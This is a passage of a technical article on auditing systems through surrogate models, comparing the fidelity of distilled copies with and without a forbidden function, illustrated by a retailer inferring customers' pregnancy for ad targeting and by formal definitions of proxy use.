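# Testing by behaviour whether a system contains a forbidden function: the use of surrogate models

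## What the test asks and how it works

A surrogate test uses a system's behaviour to check whether the system performs a forbidden function. An auditor trains simpler models, called surrogates, to reproduce the system's outputs. Some surrogates are able to perform the forbidden function and others are not. If a surrogate that cannot perform it copies the outputs clearly less well than one that can, this is evidence that the system performs the function. If both copy the outputs equally well, the outputs provide no such evidence. The test suits auditors who cannot read the system's code or who doubt that they have seen all of it.

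A retailer might be forbidden to use pregnancy status when it chooses advertisements. An auditor can submit customer records, each a list of past purchases, and see which advertisements the retailer's system returns. No record states whether the customer is pregnant, but the system might infer it from the purchases and send diaper coupons for that reason. It might also send them just because the customer bought diapers last month. The auditor has to determine whether the system is using pregnancy status from the records and advertisements alone.

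The example is based on a real case, which Duhigg (2012) reported in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a New York Times article. Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retail chain Target, had studied the purchases of women on the store's baby-shower registry, according to the article. He found about 25 products, including unscented lotion, mineral supplements and extra-big bags of cotton balls, that could be used together to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score. Target said that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccuracies but declined to identify them, so the details rest on Duhigg's account.

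The EU's Digital Services Act also contains a rule of this kind. *Privacy win*, a statement from the European digital-rights group EDRi, quotes the Act's ban on online platforms showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data. According to *IT and data*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Data Protection Board interprets the ban as covering traits that a platform infers from shopping, such as religious belief inferred from buying particular foods. The Board gave this interpretation in guidelines that it put out for consultation in 2025.

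### The comparison

The auditor first submits several thousand customer records and stores the advertisements the system returns for each. The auditor then trains two surrogate models on these pairs.

One surrogate chooses each advertisement based only on past purchases of the same kind of product, such as diaper coupons for customers who have bought diapers and lotion coupons for those who have bought lotion. It is the *surrogate without the function* because it cannot combine purchases of lotion, zinc and cotton balls into a sign of pregnancy. The *surrogate with the function* has the same design and one extra input, an estimate of whether the customer is pregnant. The auditor computes this estimate separately, using all the customer's purchases together, and needs some customers whose pregnancy status is known from another source, as Pole had with the registry.

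The auditor then runs both surrogates on records that were not used to train them and counts how often each one matches the system. Suppose there are 1,000 of these records and the only output of interest is the diaper coupon. The system sends it to 40 customers who have bought diapers before, and to 60 who never have but whose other purchases resemble those of pregnant women. The surrogate without the function gets the 40 right and misses the 60, so it matches the system on 940 records, or 94%. The surrogate with the function also gets 50 of the 60 right, so it matches on 990, or 99%.

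In symbols, write $T(x)$ for the system's output on record $x$ and $S(x)$ for a surrogate's. The *fidelity* of the surrogate over $N$ fresh records is

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[S(x_i) = T(x_i)],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The *fidelity gap* is $F(S_{\text{with}}) - F(S_{\text{without}})$, here five percentage points. (Where the output is a number, such as a risk score, the auditor measures how far apart the two outputs are instead of counting matches.)

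The 6% of outputs that a surrogate with 94% fidelity fails to match include every coupon that might depend on an inference of pregnancy, even though 94% would look excellent by itself. Fidelity depends both on how common the suspect behaviour is and on how hard the system is to copy in general, so the auditor needs a second surrogate for comparison.

### What the auditor can reach

The *target system* is the model or program under test. A *component* is a part of it that has its own inputs and outputs. The retailer's system might, for example, contain one component that scores customers and another that lays out the coupon booklet. An auditor can test a component in the same way as a whole system, but only if the retailer lets the auditor feed inputs into that component and read its outputs.

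*Query access* means only the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. *Internal access* means the ability to read or change the code, the weights (the numbers that training sets in a model) or the activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a given input).

An auditor may be able to copy a system almost as well through queries alone as with access to its weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that use 25 clinical variables to predict how patients fare after a stroke. Astra submitted patient data to the models and used their predictions to write surrogate formulas with a median of 128 terms. On later patients the formulas had a mean $R^2$ of 0.976, so they reproduced nearly 98% of the variation in the models' outputs. For two neural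 networks, Liu and Yang also ran the audit with the weights available, and the $R^2$ was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 through queries alone.

Two networks are little evidence, and both were tiny, with at most two layers of 32 units. An advertising system with thousands of products would be much harder to copy. Even unlimited querying could not establish how a system computes its outputs, because two programs can return the same output for every input and still compute it by different steps. A rule against inferring pregnancy may well be about those steps.

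### Training on another model's outputs

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers. To train one, a programmer supplies example inputs, each paired with a desired output, and a procedure gradually changes the numbers until the formula's outputs come close to the desired ones. The desired outputs are usually facts about the world, such as whether a customer used a coupon.

In *distillation*, a trainer runs a collection of inputs through an existing model, often called the teacher, records its outputs, and trains a new model, the student, to produce the same outputs. The trainer doesn't need to know the right answers or how the teacher works. In a surrogate test, the target system is the teacher and the surrogates are its students.

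The technique began as a way to save computing power. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, turned large ensembles (groups of models that pool their predictions) into smaller and faster models, usually without much loss of performance. Auditors can also use such copies to learn what a task requires. If a model with few layers closely copies one with many, then the task, as the larger model performs it, did not require the extra layers. A surrogate test applies this reasoning to a forbidden function. If a surrogate without the function closely copies the original model, the behaviour does not require the function, though the original may still contain it.

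A surrogate should imitate the target system's mistakes as well as its correct outputs. If the retailer's system sends diaper coupons to a retired man who buys a lot of unscented lotion, a faithful surrogate sends them too. The auditor therefore wants *fidelity*, which measures agreement with the target system, rather than *accuracy*, which measures agreement with the correct answer. A surrogate that corrected the system's errors would lose some of the best evidence, because a mistaken coupon for a man whose purchases resemble a pregnant woman's is a fairly direct clue to how the system works.

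A surrogate can also match a system's outputs but respond differently when the input changes. *Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined when openly available language models can stand in for closed ones, using eleven models from four families. It compared the models' predictions and how those predictions changed when the researchers left out one piece of the input at a time. The models agreed substantially less on the changes than on the predictions. An auditor of the retailer would therefore do well to delete the lotion from some records, submit them again, and check whether the surrogate's advertisements change where the system's do.

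### Can, does, depends

Three questions about the retailer are easy to confuse: whether its system can infer pregnancy, whether it does so, and whether the advertisements depend on that inference.

The rule in this case should not forbid the ability to infer protected information, because a retailer with detailed purchase histories will nearly always have that ability. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, point out that nobody can guarantee that a company with strong background knowledge is unable to infer this information. They ask instead that the system "simulate ignorance". A system meets this requirement if it does not infer the protected information, even if it could, or if it does but the inference does not affect its decisions. A stricter rule that forbids the inference itself would not allow the second option.

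A system can perform a forbidden function without its outputs depending on it. A retailer might compute a pregnancy score for every customer and file it in a report for the planning department, but never use it to choose advertisements. An auditor with query access sees the same advertisements whether or not the score exists, so no surrogate, however well built, can reveal it.

Advertisements can also follow pregnancy closely when the system makes no inference. An executive told Duhigg that Target could send each customer a booklet with coupons for whatever that customer had bought the week before. Pregnant customers would receive more coupons for supplements and unscented lotion than other people, because they buy more of these products. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that finds an attribute's influence even where the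 model never refers to it, and the method would probably detect the influence of pregnancy on this booklet. That result is useful to an auditor who cares about unequal treatment, but it does not settle whether the system infers anything. The surrogate without the function is better suited to that question, since a rule that repeats last week's shopping list copies the booklet perfectly.

Deliberate disguise makes a forbidden function harder to detect. The same executive said that Target mixed in advertisements for things pregnant women would never buy, such as a lawn mower next to the diapers, so that the choice looked random. This may fool a customer with one booklet, but it does not change who gets the diaper coupon, which an auditor with thousands of booklets can check. Datta and colleagues describe a more thorough disguise, in which an imagined retailer also sends baby advertisements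 to people who are not pregnant and shop there too rarely to ever see them. This removes the association between pregnancy and the advertisements across all customers. They consider this scheme hard to distinguish from harmless advertising by measuring associations from outside, and they examine the program's code instead.

A pair of surrogates might still detect it if both take shopping frequency as an input. Among frequent shoppers, the pregnancy estimate determines who gets the advertisement, so the surrogate that has the estimate should copy the system better. This is only an argument, which an experiment could prove wrong.

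The fidelity gap is closest to a measure of dependence. A gap suggests that the advertisements depend on the result of the forbidden function, or on something correlated with it, such as the customer's age or the presence of small children at home. If the advertisements depend on pregnancy status and no input supplies that status, some part of the system has to compute it, so the system *performs* the function. This argument fails when an input does supply the status. In one of Datta and colleagues' examples, the retailer gets pregnancy status from the prescriptions at its own pharmacy, which breaks the rule without any inference. When there is no gap, the auditor knows that the behaviour on these records does not require the function, but not whether the system could perform it or performs it with no visible effect.

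### The procedure and its origins

Distillation came out of model compression. The idea of using it on systems that judge people came from audits of scoring systems. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, trained readable copies of risk scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, compared copies of a criminal-risk score with and without race as an input to the copy. The interest in hidden computations, rather than hidden inputs, comes more from research on game-playing networks, where researchers ask whether a network works out future moves or only reacts to the current position.

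No standard protocol joins these lines of work. Put together, they suggest the following order:

1. State the forbidden function precisely enough that the system's behaviour can count for or against it.
2. Choose a surrogate that cannot perform the function, and a second one that differs from it only in having the function or its result.
3. Query the target system, train both surrogates on its outputs, and measure their fidelity on fresh inputs.
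4. Interpret the fidelity gap, after running the same test on a *positive control*, a system known to contain the function.
5. Where internal access is available, check the verdict against what the system computes inside.

Researchers have queried systems and trained surrogates on the answers many times. Work by Rudin and colleagues provides a precedent for comparing two surrogates, but they withheld an input, which only requires deleting a column from a table. Withholding a computation is much harder, because a flexible surrogate given the full purchase history may learn to infer pregnancy while copying a system that does so. The restriction to purchases of the same kind in the retailer example is a reasoned answer to this problem, but it has not been tested.

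Liu and Yang's work offers a partial precedent for positive controls. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of their clinical models, such as understating the risk for a subgroup of patients, and Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Those flaws changed the predictions by design, but a forbidden function may change the outputs only slightly. A control for the retailer would therefore have to include versions in which the pregnancy score changes only a few advertisements.

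## Stating the forbidden function so that it can be tested

A rule such as "the system must not infer pregnancy" is too ambiguous to test. It may mean that pregnancy must not affect the advertisements, or that no step of the program may work out who is pregnant. A retailer that stores pregnancy scores but never uses them obeys the rule on the first reading and breaks it on the second.

The first reading is a *behavioural definition*, which mentions only inputs and outputs. The second is a *structural definition*, which mentions the steps or parts a system uses to compute its outputs. Surrogates learn only from inputs and outputs, so a surrogate test can directly check whether a system meets a behavioural definition. For a structural definition, the auditor also needs an argument that the behaviour is unlikely to come from any other structure.

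### Behavioural and structural definitions

Research on language models has produced both kinds of definition for the term *induction head*, and people often confuse them. An induction head is a type of *attention head*, one of many small components in a transformer (the usual design for a language model) that carry information from earlier words in a text to the current one. Under the behavioural definition, an attention head is an induction head if it passes a test on repeated random sequences. When a word A that was earlier followed by B appears again, the head must carry information from that B and make the model more likely to produce B next.

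The structural definition also requires an earlier head to pass along which word came before each word, so that the induction head can find the word that followed the last A. The two definitions overlap only in part. Even in very small models, heads that pass the test often do other jobs, so a researcher who has only run the test knows less about the mechanism than the name "induction head" suggests.

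*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a structural definition of a function that matters to auditors of planning. Under this definition, a system is an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it isn't an optimizer, though the person who designed it was.

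A behavioural definition can be so broad that everything meets it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term *behavioural objective* for the objective that a system appears to pursue, judged from outside. Any object has one, since an observer can always credit a bottle cap with the objective of behaving exactly like a bottle cap. An auditor who defined planning as "acting as if in pursuit of an objective" would therefore find it in every object.

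Still, behavioural definitions are much easier to check, and they can be used before anyone understands the mechanism. People could recognise fire by its heat and light even when the leading theory of how it worked, that burning released a substance called phlogiston, was wrong. A behavioural definition is also the natural choice when the behaviour itself causes the harm. If a coupon booklet reveals a customer's pregnancy to her family, it matters little to her which subroutine chose the coupons.

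The main advantage of a structural definition is that it lets us predict behaviour in new conditions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and it would behave the same way in the training mazes in either case. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the two versions would go to different places. Someone who knew which objective the program contained could say in advance where it would go.

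A third option lies between the two kinds. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an online essay from research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares two simple machines for reading strings of symbols. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several alternatives at once, and a deterministic one follows a single path. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent with the same outputs, though usually with exponentially more internal states, so outputs alone cannot show which type a machine is. The essay proposes calling a machine "behaviourally" nondeterministic to the extent that a nondeterministic automaton is the simpler description of what it does.

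That proposal is close to what a surrogate test measures. A large enough surrogate could copy almost any behaviour without the forbidden function, so comparing surrogates is informative only when their size is limited. One commenter on the essay objected to another of its examples, a maze-solver that might use either rules of thumb or a systematic search. He argued that the two would behave alike only on the mazes someone happened to try. This is a reason for auditors to submit unusual inputs.

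### What behaviour can reveal about structure

The auditor's problem is a special case of the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Roughly, an agent-like architecture has a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. A huge table listing a good response to every situation would behave like an agent but have none of these parts.

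A defender of the implication can reply that somebody had to fill in the table, and that this may have taken an agent-like search. The claim then becomes that the architecture exists in the program or in its history. This revised claim is of limited use to an auditor. If a retailer's analysts once used pregnancy scores to write a fixed list of coupon recipients, the program that reads out the list today makes no inference, and it breaks the rule only if the rule covers how the list was made.

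*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a partial result about agents that receive a goal and choose actions in an environment with a finite number of states. The paper defines a *world model* as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If an agent achieves a suitable range of multi-step goals nearly as often as the best possible agent would, its choices alone are enough to recover these probabilities approximately.

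The method consists of offering the agent awkward choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The agent may pursue either of two goals: to try the action a hundred times and land in $s'$ at most $k$ times, or to try it a hundred times and land there more than $k$ times. Its first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so as the researcher raises $k$ the choice switches near $k = 100p$, and the switching point gives an estimate of $p$. The error of the estimate is at most

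$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which it falls short of the best agent. With $p = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.075.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. For the random agents, $\delta$ must be below one half, because at one half an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a fair coin every time and reveal nothing.

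These theorems concern the information in an agent's choices. The procedure uses only those choices, so it would recover the same probabilities from a lookup table that made the same ones. Richens and colleagues say that the result does not show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. In Cifuentes's partly observed case, for example, the best strategy for the test goals after the first move is to move at random. Richens and colleagues also proved that when an agent pursues only the immediate result of its next action, even optimal behaviour need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

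For the retailer, the corresponding question is whether some step of the program computes who is pregnant, and that question needs a structural definition.

### A structural definition of using protected information

Datta and colleagues worked out such a definition in full for the retailer's case, aiming to cover programs that use pregnancy status even though no field in the data records it. A program meets the definition if some part of it produces a result that stands in for pregnancy and affects the output.

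The first part is the *proxy*. Let $Z$ be the protected information, here whether a customer is pregnant, and let $X$ be some other quantity. $X$ is a *perfect proxy* for $Z$ if there are functions $f$ and $g$ such that

$$\Pr(Z = f(X)) = \Pr(X = g(Z)) = 1.$$

A perfect proxy and the attribute it stands for must each predict the other without error. A flag that is 0 for every pregnant customer and 1 for everyone else is still a perfect proxy for pregnancy, since only the labels differ. A full purchase history is not a perfect proxy because, although it may predict pregnancy, pregnancy does not predict the whole history. If prediction in one direction were enough, nearly any program that read purchase histories would contain a proxy, whatever it did with them.

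Datta and colleagues find the pieces of a program by cutting it in two. A *decomposition* of a program $p$ consists of a part $p_1$, which computes an intermediate result $X$, and a remainder $p_2$, which takes $X$ as an additional input and produces the output. Substituting $p_1$ for $X$ in $p_2$ must give the original program. The decomposition is *influential* if changing $X$ changes the output of $p_2$ for at least one setting of the other inputs. A program has *proxy use* of $Z$ if it has an influential decomposition in which $X$ is a proxy for $Z$.

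Taken literally, this is both too strict and too lenient. A pregnancy score that is right 99% of the time is not a perfect proxy, and an intermediate result that matters for one freak record is influential. Datta and colleagues therefore measure both properties. They use entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x \Pr(x)\log_2 \Pr(x)$, which expresses uncertainty about $X$ in bits: it is 0 for a value that is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. $H(X|Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after one learns $Z$, and $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. The *association* between the two is

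$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)}{H(X,Z)}.$$

The association equals 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 when the two variables are independent. It falls quickly as the proxy becomes less accurate. If half of all customers are pregnant and a flag correctly classifies 90% of each group, each conditional entropy is 0.469, the joint entropy is 1.469, and the association is only 0.36.

The *influence* of the intermediate result is the chance that redrawing it changes the output. Take a random customer's record $R$, replace the value of $p_1$ with the value it has for a second random customer $R'$, and leave everything else alone:

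$$\iota(p_1,p_2) = \Pr\big(p_2(R, p_1(R)) \neq p_2(R, p_1(R'))\big).$$

An auditor then sets a minimum for association and another for influence. The program has proxy use at those thresholds if some decomposition reaches both.

### Why input-output definitions run into trouble

The definition depends on how a programmer wrote the program, which is inconvenient for an auditor with query access. A definition in terms of the function alone, the pairing of inputs with outputs, would be more useful. Datta and colleagues list four properties that one might reasonably want from it:

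- *Explicit use*: if the protected information is itself an input, and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use.
- *Preprocessing*: if a model with proxy use receives some quantity as an input, and that quantity can be computed exactly from the other inputs, a model that computes it for itself still has proxy use.
- *Dummy*: adding or removing an input that has no effect on the output does not alter the verdict.
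- *Independence*: if the inputs, taken together, are independent of the protected information, the model does not have proxy use.

Their Theorem 1 is that no definition can satisfy all four. The proof uses only three yes-or-no quantities. Suppose that half of all customers are pregnant ($Z = 1$), and that the retailer tosses a fair coin $C$ for each customer. The third quantity, $M = C \oplus Z$, is 1 when exactly one of $C$ and $Z$ is 1. Any two of the three are independent, so knowing $M$ alone does not help predict pregnancy.

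The first model receives $M$ and $Z$ and sends an advertisement when $M \oplus Z = 1$.

| Pregnant, $Z$ | Coin, $C$ | $M = C \oplus Z$ | Output, $M \oplus Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With $M$ fixed, changing $Z$ changes the output, so by explicit use the model has proxy use of pregnancy. If we add the coin $C$ as a third input that the model ignores, it still has proxy use by the dummy property. If the model then computes $M$ from $C$ and $Z$ instead of receiving it, it still has proxy use by preprocessing. Its output is now $(C \oplus Z) \oplus Z = C$, as the table confirms. Pregnancy no longer affects the output, so by the dummy property we can remove $Z$ and the model still has proxy use of pregnancy. But this model reads only the coin, advertising on heads, and the coin is independent of pregnancy, so the independence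 property contradicts this by implying that the model has no such proxy use.

One of the four properties has to be dropped, and dropping any of them causes a problem. Without explicit use, the definition might clear a retailer that read pregnancy status from its own pharmacy's prescriptions and let it change the advertisements. Without preprocessing, the retailer could delete the pregnancy field, rebuild it from purchases, and escape detection, which is the evasion the test is meant to catch. Without the dummy property, a verdict could change because someone had attached an unused column to the database. If independence were dropped, the auditor might have to count a coin toss as a forbidden inference.

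Datta and colleagues avoid the choice by restating the properties for program texts instead of functions. The text $(C \oplus Z) \oplus Z$ mentions pregnancy and the text $C$ does not, so they are different programs and may receive different verdicts. The last step of the proof then fails because $Z$ is no longer an unused input that an auditor can remove without rewriting the program. The drawback is that two programs with identical outputs can differ in whether they have proxy use.

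### Two programs with identical outputs

The disguised advertising scheme from the first section illustrates this drawback. In Datta and colleagues' version, each customer has bought one of four equally common products. Only pregnant customers buy $a_1$ or $a_2$, such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion, and only the others buy $n_1$ or $n_2$, such as alcohol and camping gear. Half of the customers have high engagement, meaning they look at the store's advertisements, and engagement is independent of pregnancy. A high-engagement customer gets the baby advertisement if she bought $a_1$ or $a_2$, and a low-engagement customer gets it if she bought $n_1$ or $n_2$. So half of the pregnant customers and half of the others receive the advertisement, as the disguise requires.

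Program A first computes "bought $a_1$ or $a_2$" and then uses engagement. The intermediate result matches pregnancy exactly, so both conditional entropies are 0 and the association is 1. A redraw changes the intermediate result half the time, and each change reverses the output, so the influence is 0.5.

Program B never computes that result. It lists the four combinations that lead to an advertisement: $a_1$ with high engagement, $a_2$ with high engagement, $n_1$ with low engagement, and $n_2$ with low engagement. Suppose that the record has a separate yes-or-no entry for each product. The entry "bought $a_1$" is one of the pieces most closely associated with pregnancy. Half of the pregnant customers and none of the others bought $a_1$, so $H(X|Z) = 0.5$. A customer who bought $a_1$ is certainly pregnant, and a third of the other customers, who make up three quarters of the total, are pregnant,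 so $H(Z|X) = 0.75 \times 0.918 = 0.689$. The joint entropy is 1.5, and the association is $1 - 1.189/1.5$, or about 0.21. The first two combinations together, "bought $a_1$ or $a_2$ and has high engagement", have the same association and an influence of 0.31. No other piece of B has a higher association.

With thresholds of, say, 0.5 for association and 0.2 for influence, A has proxy use and B does not, although every customer gets the same advertisements from both. Lowering the association threshold to 0.2 would catch B, but also harmless programs. Datta and colleagues describe one, here called program H, that advertises to everyone who bought $a_1$ or $n_1$, an arbitrary pair of products with respect to pregnancy. In H, the entry "bought $a_1$" has association 0.21 and influence 0.31, the same figures as B.

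The auditor can try rewriting the programs before cutting them up. B's first two combinations have "high engagement" in common, so they simplify to "high engagement, and bought $a_1$ or $a_2$", which exposes the perfect proxy. But H can also be rewritten as "if the customer bought $a_1$ or $a_2$, advertise only if she bought $a_1$; if she bought neither, advertise only if she bought $n_1$". This form is pointless, but it contains a perfect proxy with some influence.

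| Program | Piece examined | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | bought $a_1$ or $a_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, as listed | high engagement and bought $a_1$ or $a_2$ | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| B, simplified | bought $a_1$ or $a_2$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| H, as written | bought $a_1$ | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| H, rewritten | bought $a_1$ or $a_2$ | 1 | 0.25 |

Whether B has proxy use therefore depends on which rewritings count. If none do, B has no proxy use. If all equivalent programs count, H has proxy use as well, and so would almost any program that reads purchases. Datta and colleagues allow some rewritings but not all. Their method, which searches a program's code for such pieces, can regroup terms, and their appendix also allows rearrangement by the distributive law, which turns $xy + xz$ into $x(y + z)$. Applied to "and" and "or", that law simplifies B but does not change H.

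This is a sensible boundary, but a programmer can avoid it. If B tested its four combinations in a chain of separate if-then instructions, there would be no "or" to which the distributive law could apply. The form of the data also matters. If the record has a single field that names the product, that field has an association of 0.5 with pregnancy in both B and H. Datta and colleagues assume that the operator does not try to evade detection, which makes the dependence on wording less of a problem, but a retailer that deliberately masks its advertising hardly fits that assumption.

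### Deciding which uses are acceptable

Datta and colleagues count a program's proxy use as a violation of privacy only if people judge that particular use inappropriate. A lender, for example, has an obvious reason to consider income, even though income may reveal something about health. The definition represents the people who make this judgment as a "normative judgment oracle". Datta and colleagues suggest that in a large company, a compliance team with experts in law, ethics and technology could fill this role.

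The same separation appears in a companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), by Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues. They apply their definitions to a bank that uses zip codes in place of race when it approves home loans. American law makes distinctions that no measure of association could produce. They observe that it does not treat voluntary attributes such as hair style as proxies for race, even where the correlation is high, and that business necessity can excuse the use of other attributes.

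Analysing the code returns the piece that acts as the proxy, so the people who judge can see that it combines, say, lotion and vitamins, and ask why. A surrogate test returns only a difference in fidelity, so they have to decide what the system may use before the test, as part of stating the forbidden function.

*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a regulator testing a bank's loan model. The bank discloses the model's inputs and how it obtains them, and lets the regulator submit applications and see the decisions. The bank can ask the regulator to declare certain inputs *allowed*, such as salary, even though salary is correlated with gender. It has to justify the request, and whether to allow an input may be contentious. In one of the paper's examples, a state government prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because such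 people have done well in the past, and this preference disadvantages African-American applicants.

### A statement for the surrogate test

Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, a system is fair only if changing an applicant's sensitive attributes, while the allowed inputs stay fixed, never changes the decision. The definition does not refer to program text. To deal with proxies, they add a condition on the inputs. In its preliminary form, the condition is that once the allowed inputs are known, learning the other inputs must not change the probability of a sensitive attribute by more than a small fraction of a standard deviation.

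This definition gives programs A and B the same verdict, but it gives H that verdict too. Half of the customers are pregnant, so the standard deviation is 0.5, and a purchase of $a_1$ raises the probability of pregnancy from 0.5 to 1, a shift of one standard deviation. All three programs fail if the regulator does not allow purchases as an input, and all three pass if it does, because the definition then permits any inference from purchases. A condition on inputs cannot express the rule that a retailer may look at purchases but may not work out pregnancy from them.

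A statement about the outputs can be tested. For the retailer it might read: *among this store's customers, pregnancy status does not help to predict who gets the baby advertisement, once the predictor has the permitted information.* Suppose engagement is the only permitted information. A predictor given only engagement matches programs A and B on 50% of customers, and one also given pregnancy status matches them on 100%, so the statement is false for both programs, as it should be. For program H, both predictors match 50%, so the statement is true and H passes. Nobody has tested this wording in an audit. It combines Datta and colleagues' question with Chockler and Halpern's list of allowed inputs, and the percentages follow from the example's convenient numbers.

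Before the statement means anything, the auditor has to specify the population of customers, the outside source of the protected information, and the list of permitted information. The population matters because associations that hold among one store's customers may not hold elsewhere. The list of permitted information needs the most care. If it left out engagement, pregnancy status alone would match A and B on only 50% of customers, no better than a guess, and the disguise would work. If it included the whole purchase history, a flexible predictor could infer pregnancy from it, and the statement would hold for every program in the example.

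The same form can be used for other forbidden functions. For a rule against planning ahead, the result of a search through future moves would replace pregnancy status, and the permitted information would be the current position, described without such a search. The hard part is describing the position without already including the result of the search.

By Theorem 1, no statement about outputs can have all four properties, and in the coin example this one lacks explicit use. If the coin $C$ is on the permitted list, it predicts every advertisement by itself, so the first model passes the test even though it reads the pregnancy field. Customers are no worse off, since their advertisements depend only on a coin toss. But if the law forbids the retailer to read the field at all, the auditor needs access to the code.

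## Choosing surrogates that cannot perform the function

The surrogate that receives pregnancy status is easy to build if an outside source supplies the status. The surrogate without it is harder to build, because a flexible surrogate may learn to infer pregnancy itself, which would hide the difference between the two surrogates in the test.

### Two surrogates that differ in one input

The two surrogates should have the same design and size, and the auditor should train them on the same records for the same length of time. They differ only in a single input, which holds the result of the forbidden function in one surrogate and a constant in the other. Including the constant gives both surrogates the same number of inputs and therefore the same number of parameters.

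Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this design to measure how much a language model's activations reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. They trained one simple classifier on the word plus the activations and another on the word plus a row of zeros, then subtracted the second score from the first. The usual method had compared a classifier given only the activations with one given only the word, which underrates activations that supply just what the word leaves open. For the language model ELMo, the usual method gave 0.20 bits of extra information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The paired comparison gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the difference between the layers.

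An auditor could make the same mistake with the masked advertising scheme, which shows the baby advertisement to pregnant customers with high engagement and to other customers with low engagement. A surrogate that uses only engagement matches 50% of the outputs, as does one that uses only pregnancy status. The difference between their match rates is therefore zero, even though a surrogate that uses both matches every output.

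The fidelity gap can now have an exact definition. Let $B$ be the permitted information, $Z$ the result of the forbidden function, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of all surrogates that the chosen design can produce. With $F$ for fidelity on fresh records, the gap is

$$G = \max_{S \in \mathcal{V}} F\big(S(B, Z)\big) - \max_{S \in \mathcal{V}} F\big(S(B, 0)\big).$$

Training only approximates the two maxima. If the design lets a surrogate ignore an input, $G$ cannot be negative, so a clearly negative measurement means training went wrong.

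The table shows the design applied to the masked program and to the harmless one, which advertises to everyone who bought $a_1$ or $n_1$. It also includes an added surrogate that receives the raw purchases. The figures come from counting the eight equally common combinations of product and engagement.

| Inputs of the surrogate | Match with masked program | Match with harmless program |
|---|---|---|
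| Engagement | 50% | 50% |
| Engagement and pregnancy status | 100% | 50% |
| Engagement and raw purchases | 100% | 100% |

Giving the surrogate pregnancy status as an extra input helps only with the masked program, but giving it raw purchases adds 50 points for both programs. From the purchases, the surrogate can work out pregnancy status for the masked program and look up the two products for the other. The extra input therefore has to be the function's result, not the data used to compute it.

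The size of a gap also depends on how much improvement was possible. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which also studies classifiers trained on activations, divides the gain from an extra input by the *headroom*, the difference between what the full input can explain and what the baseline can. If we take raw purchases as the full input, the headroom is 50 points for both programs, and the scaled gap is 1 for the masked program and 0 for the harmless one.

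### Why one failing surrogate proves little

The surrogate that has only engagement does equally badly on both programs, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. A further problem with real models is that surrogates often fail even when nobody has withheld anything.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained a network to sort small photographs into 100 categories, then trained students of identical design to copy it. The students agreed with their teacher on only about 77% of new photographs. A student with the teacher's weights would have matched it perfectly, but training did not produce a perfect copy. Increasing training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised agreement on the training photographs only from 79% to 83%. Students that started from weights close enough to the teacher's final ones reached nearly 100% agreement.

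How often a student agrees with its teacher depends heavily on the task. When Stanton and colleagues used a small network that read handwritten digits as the teacher, its students agreed with it more than 99% of the time. But *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which also trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, again found that agreement always fell short of 100%.

If an auditor had used one of the photograph-sorting students as a surrogate without the function, it would have failed on nearly a quarter of the photographs, and the auditor might have blamed the missing function. A second surrogate with the same design would probably fail about as often, so the gap between their failure rates would be close to but not exactly zero. Agreement varied across ten repetitions with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, so a gap of half a point could easily be chance.

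Pairing does not remove every difficulty of this kind. Suppose the advertisements follow a complicated but innocent rule that the surrogate could learn from the permitted information, but training fails to find it. Pregnancy status might then provide a shortcut to the same outputs, producing a gap. If more records and longer training shrink the gap, the auditor should suspect this explanation.

### Removing the information

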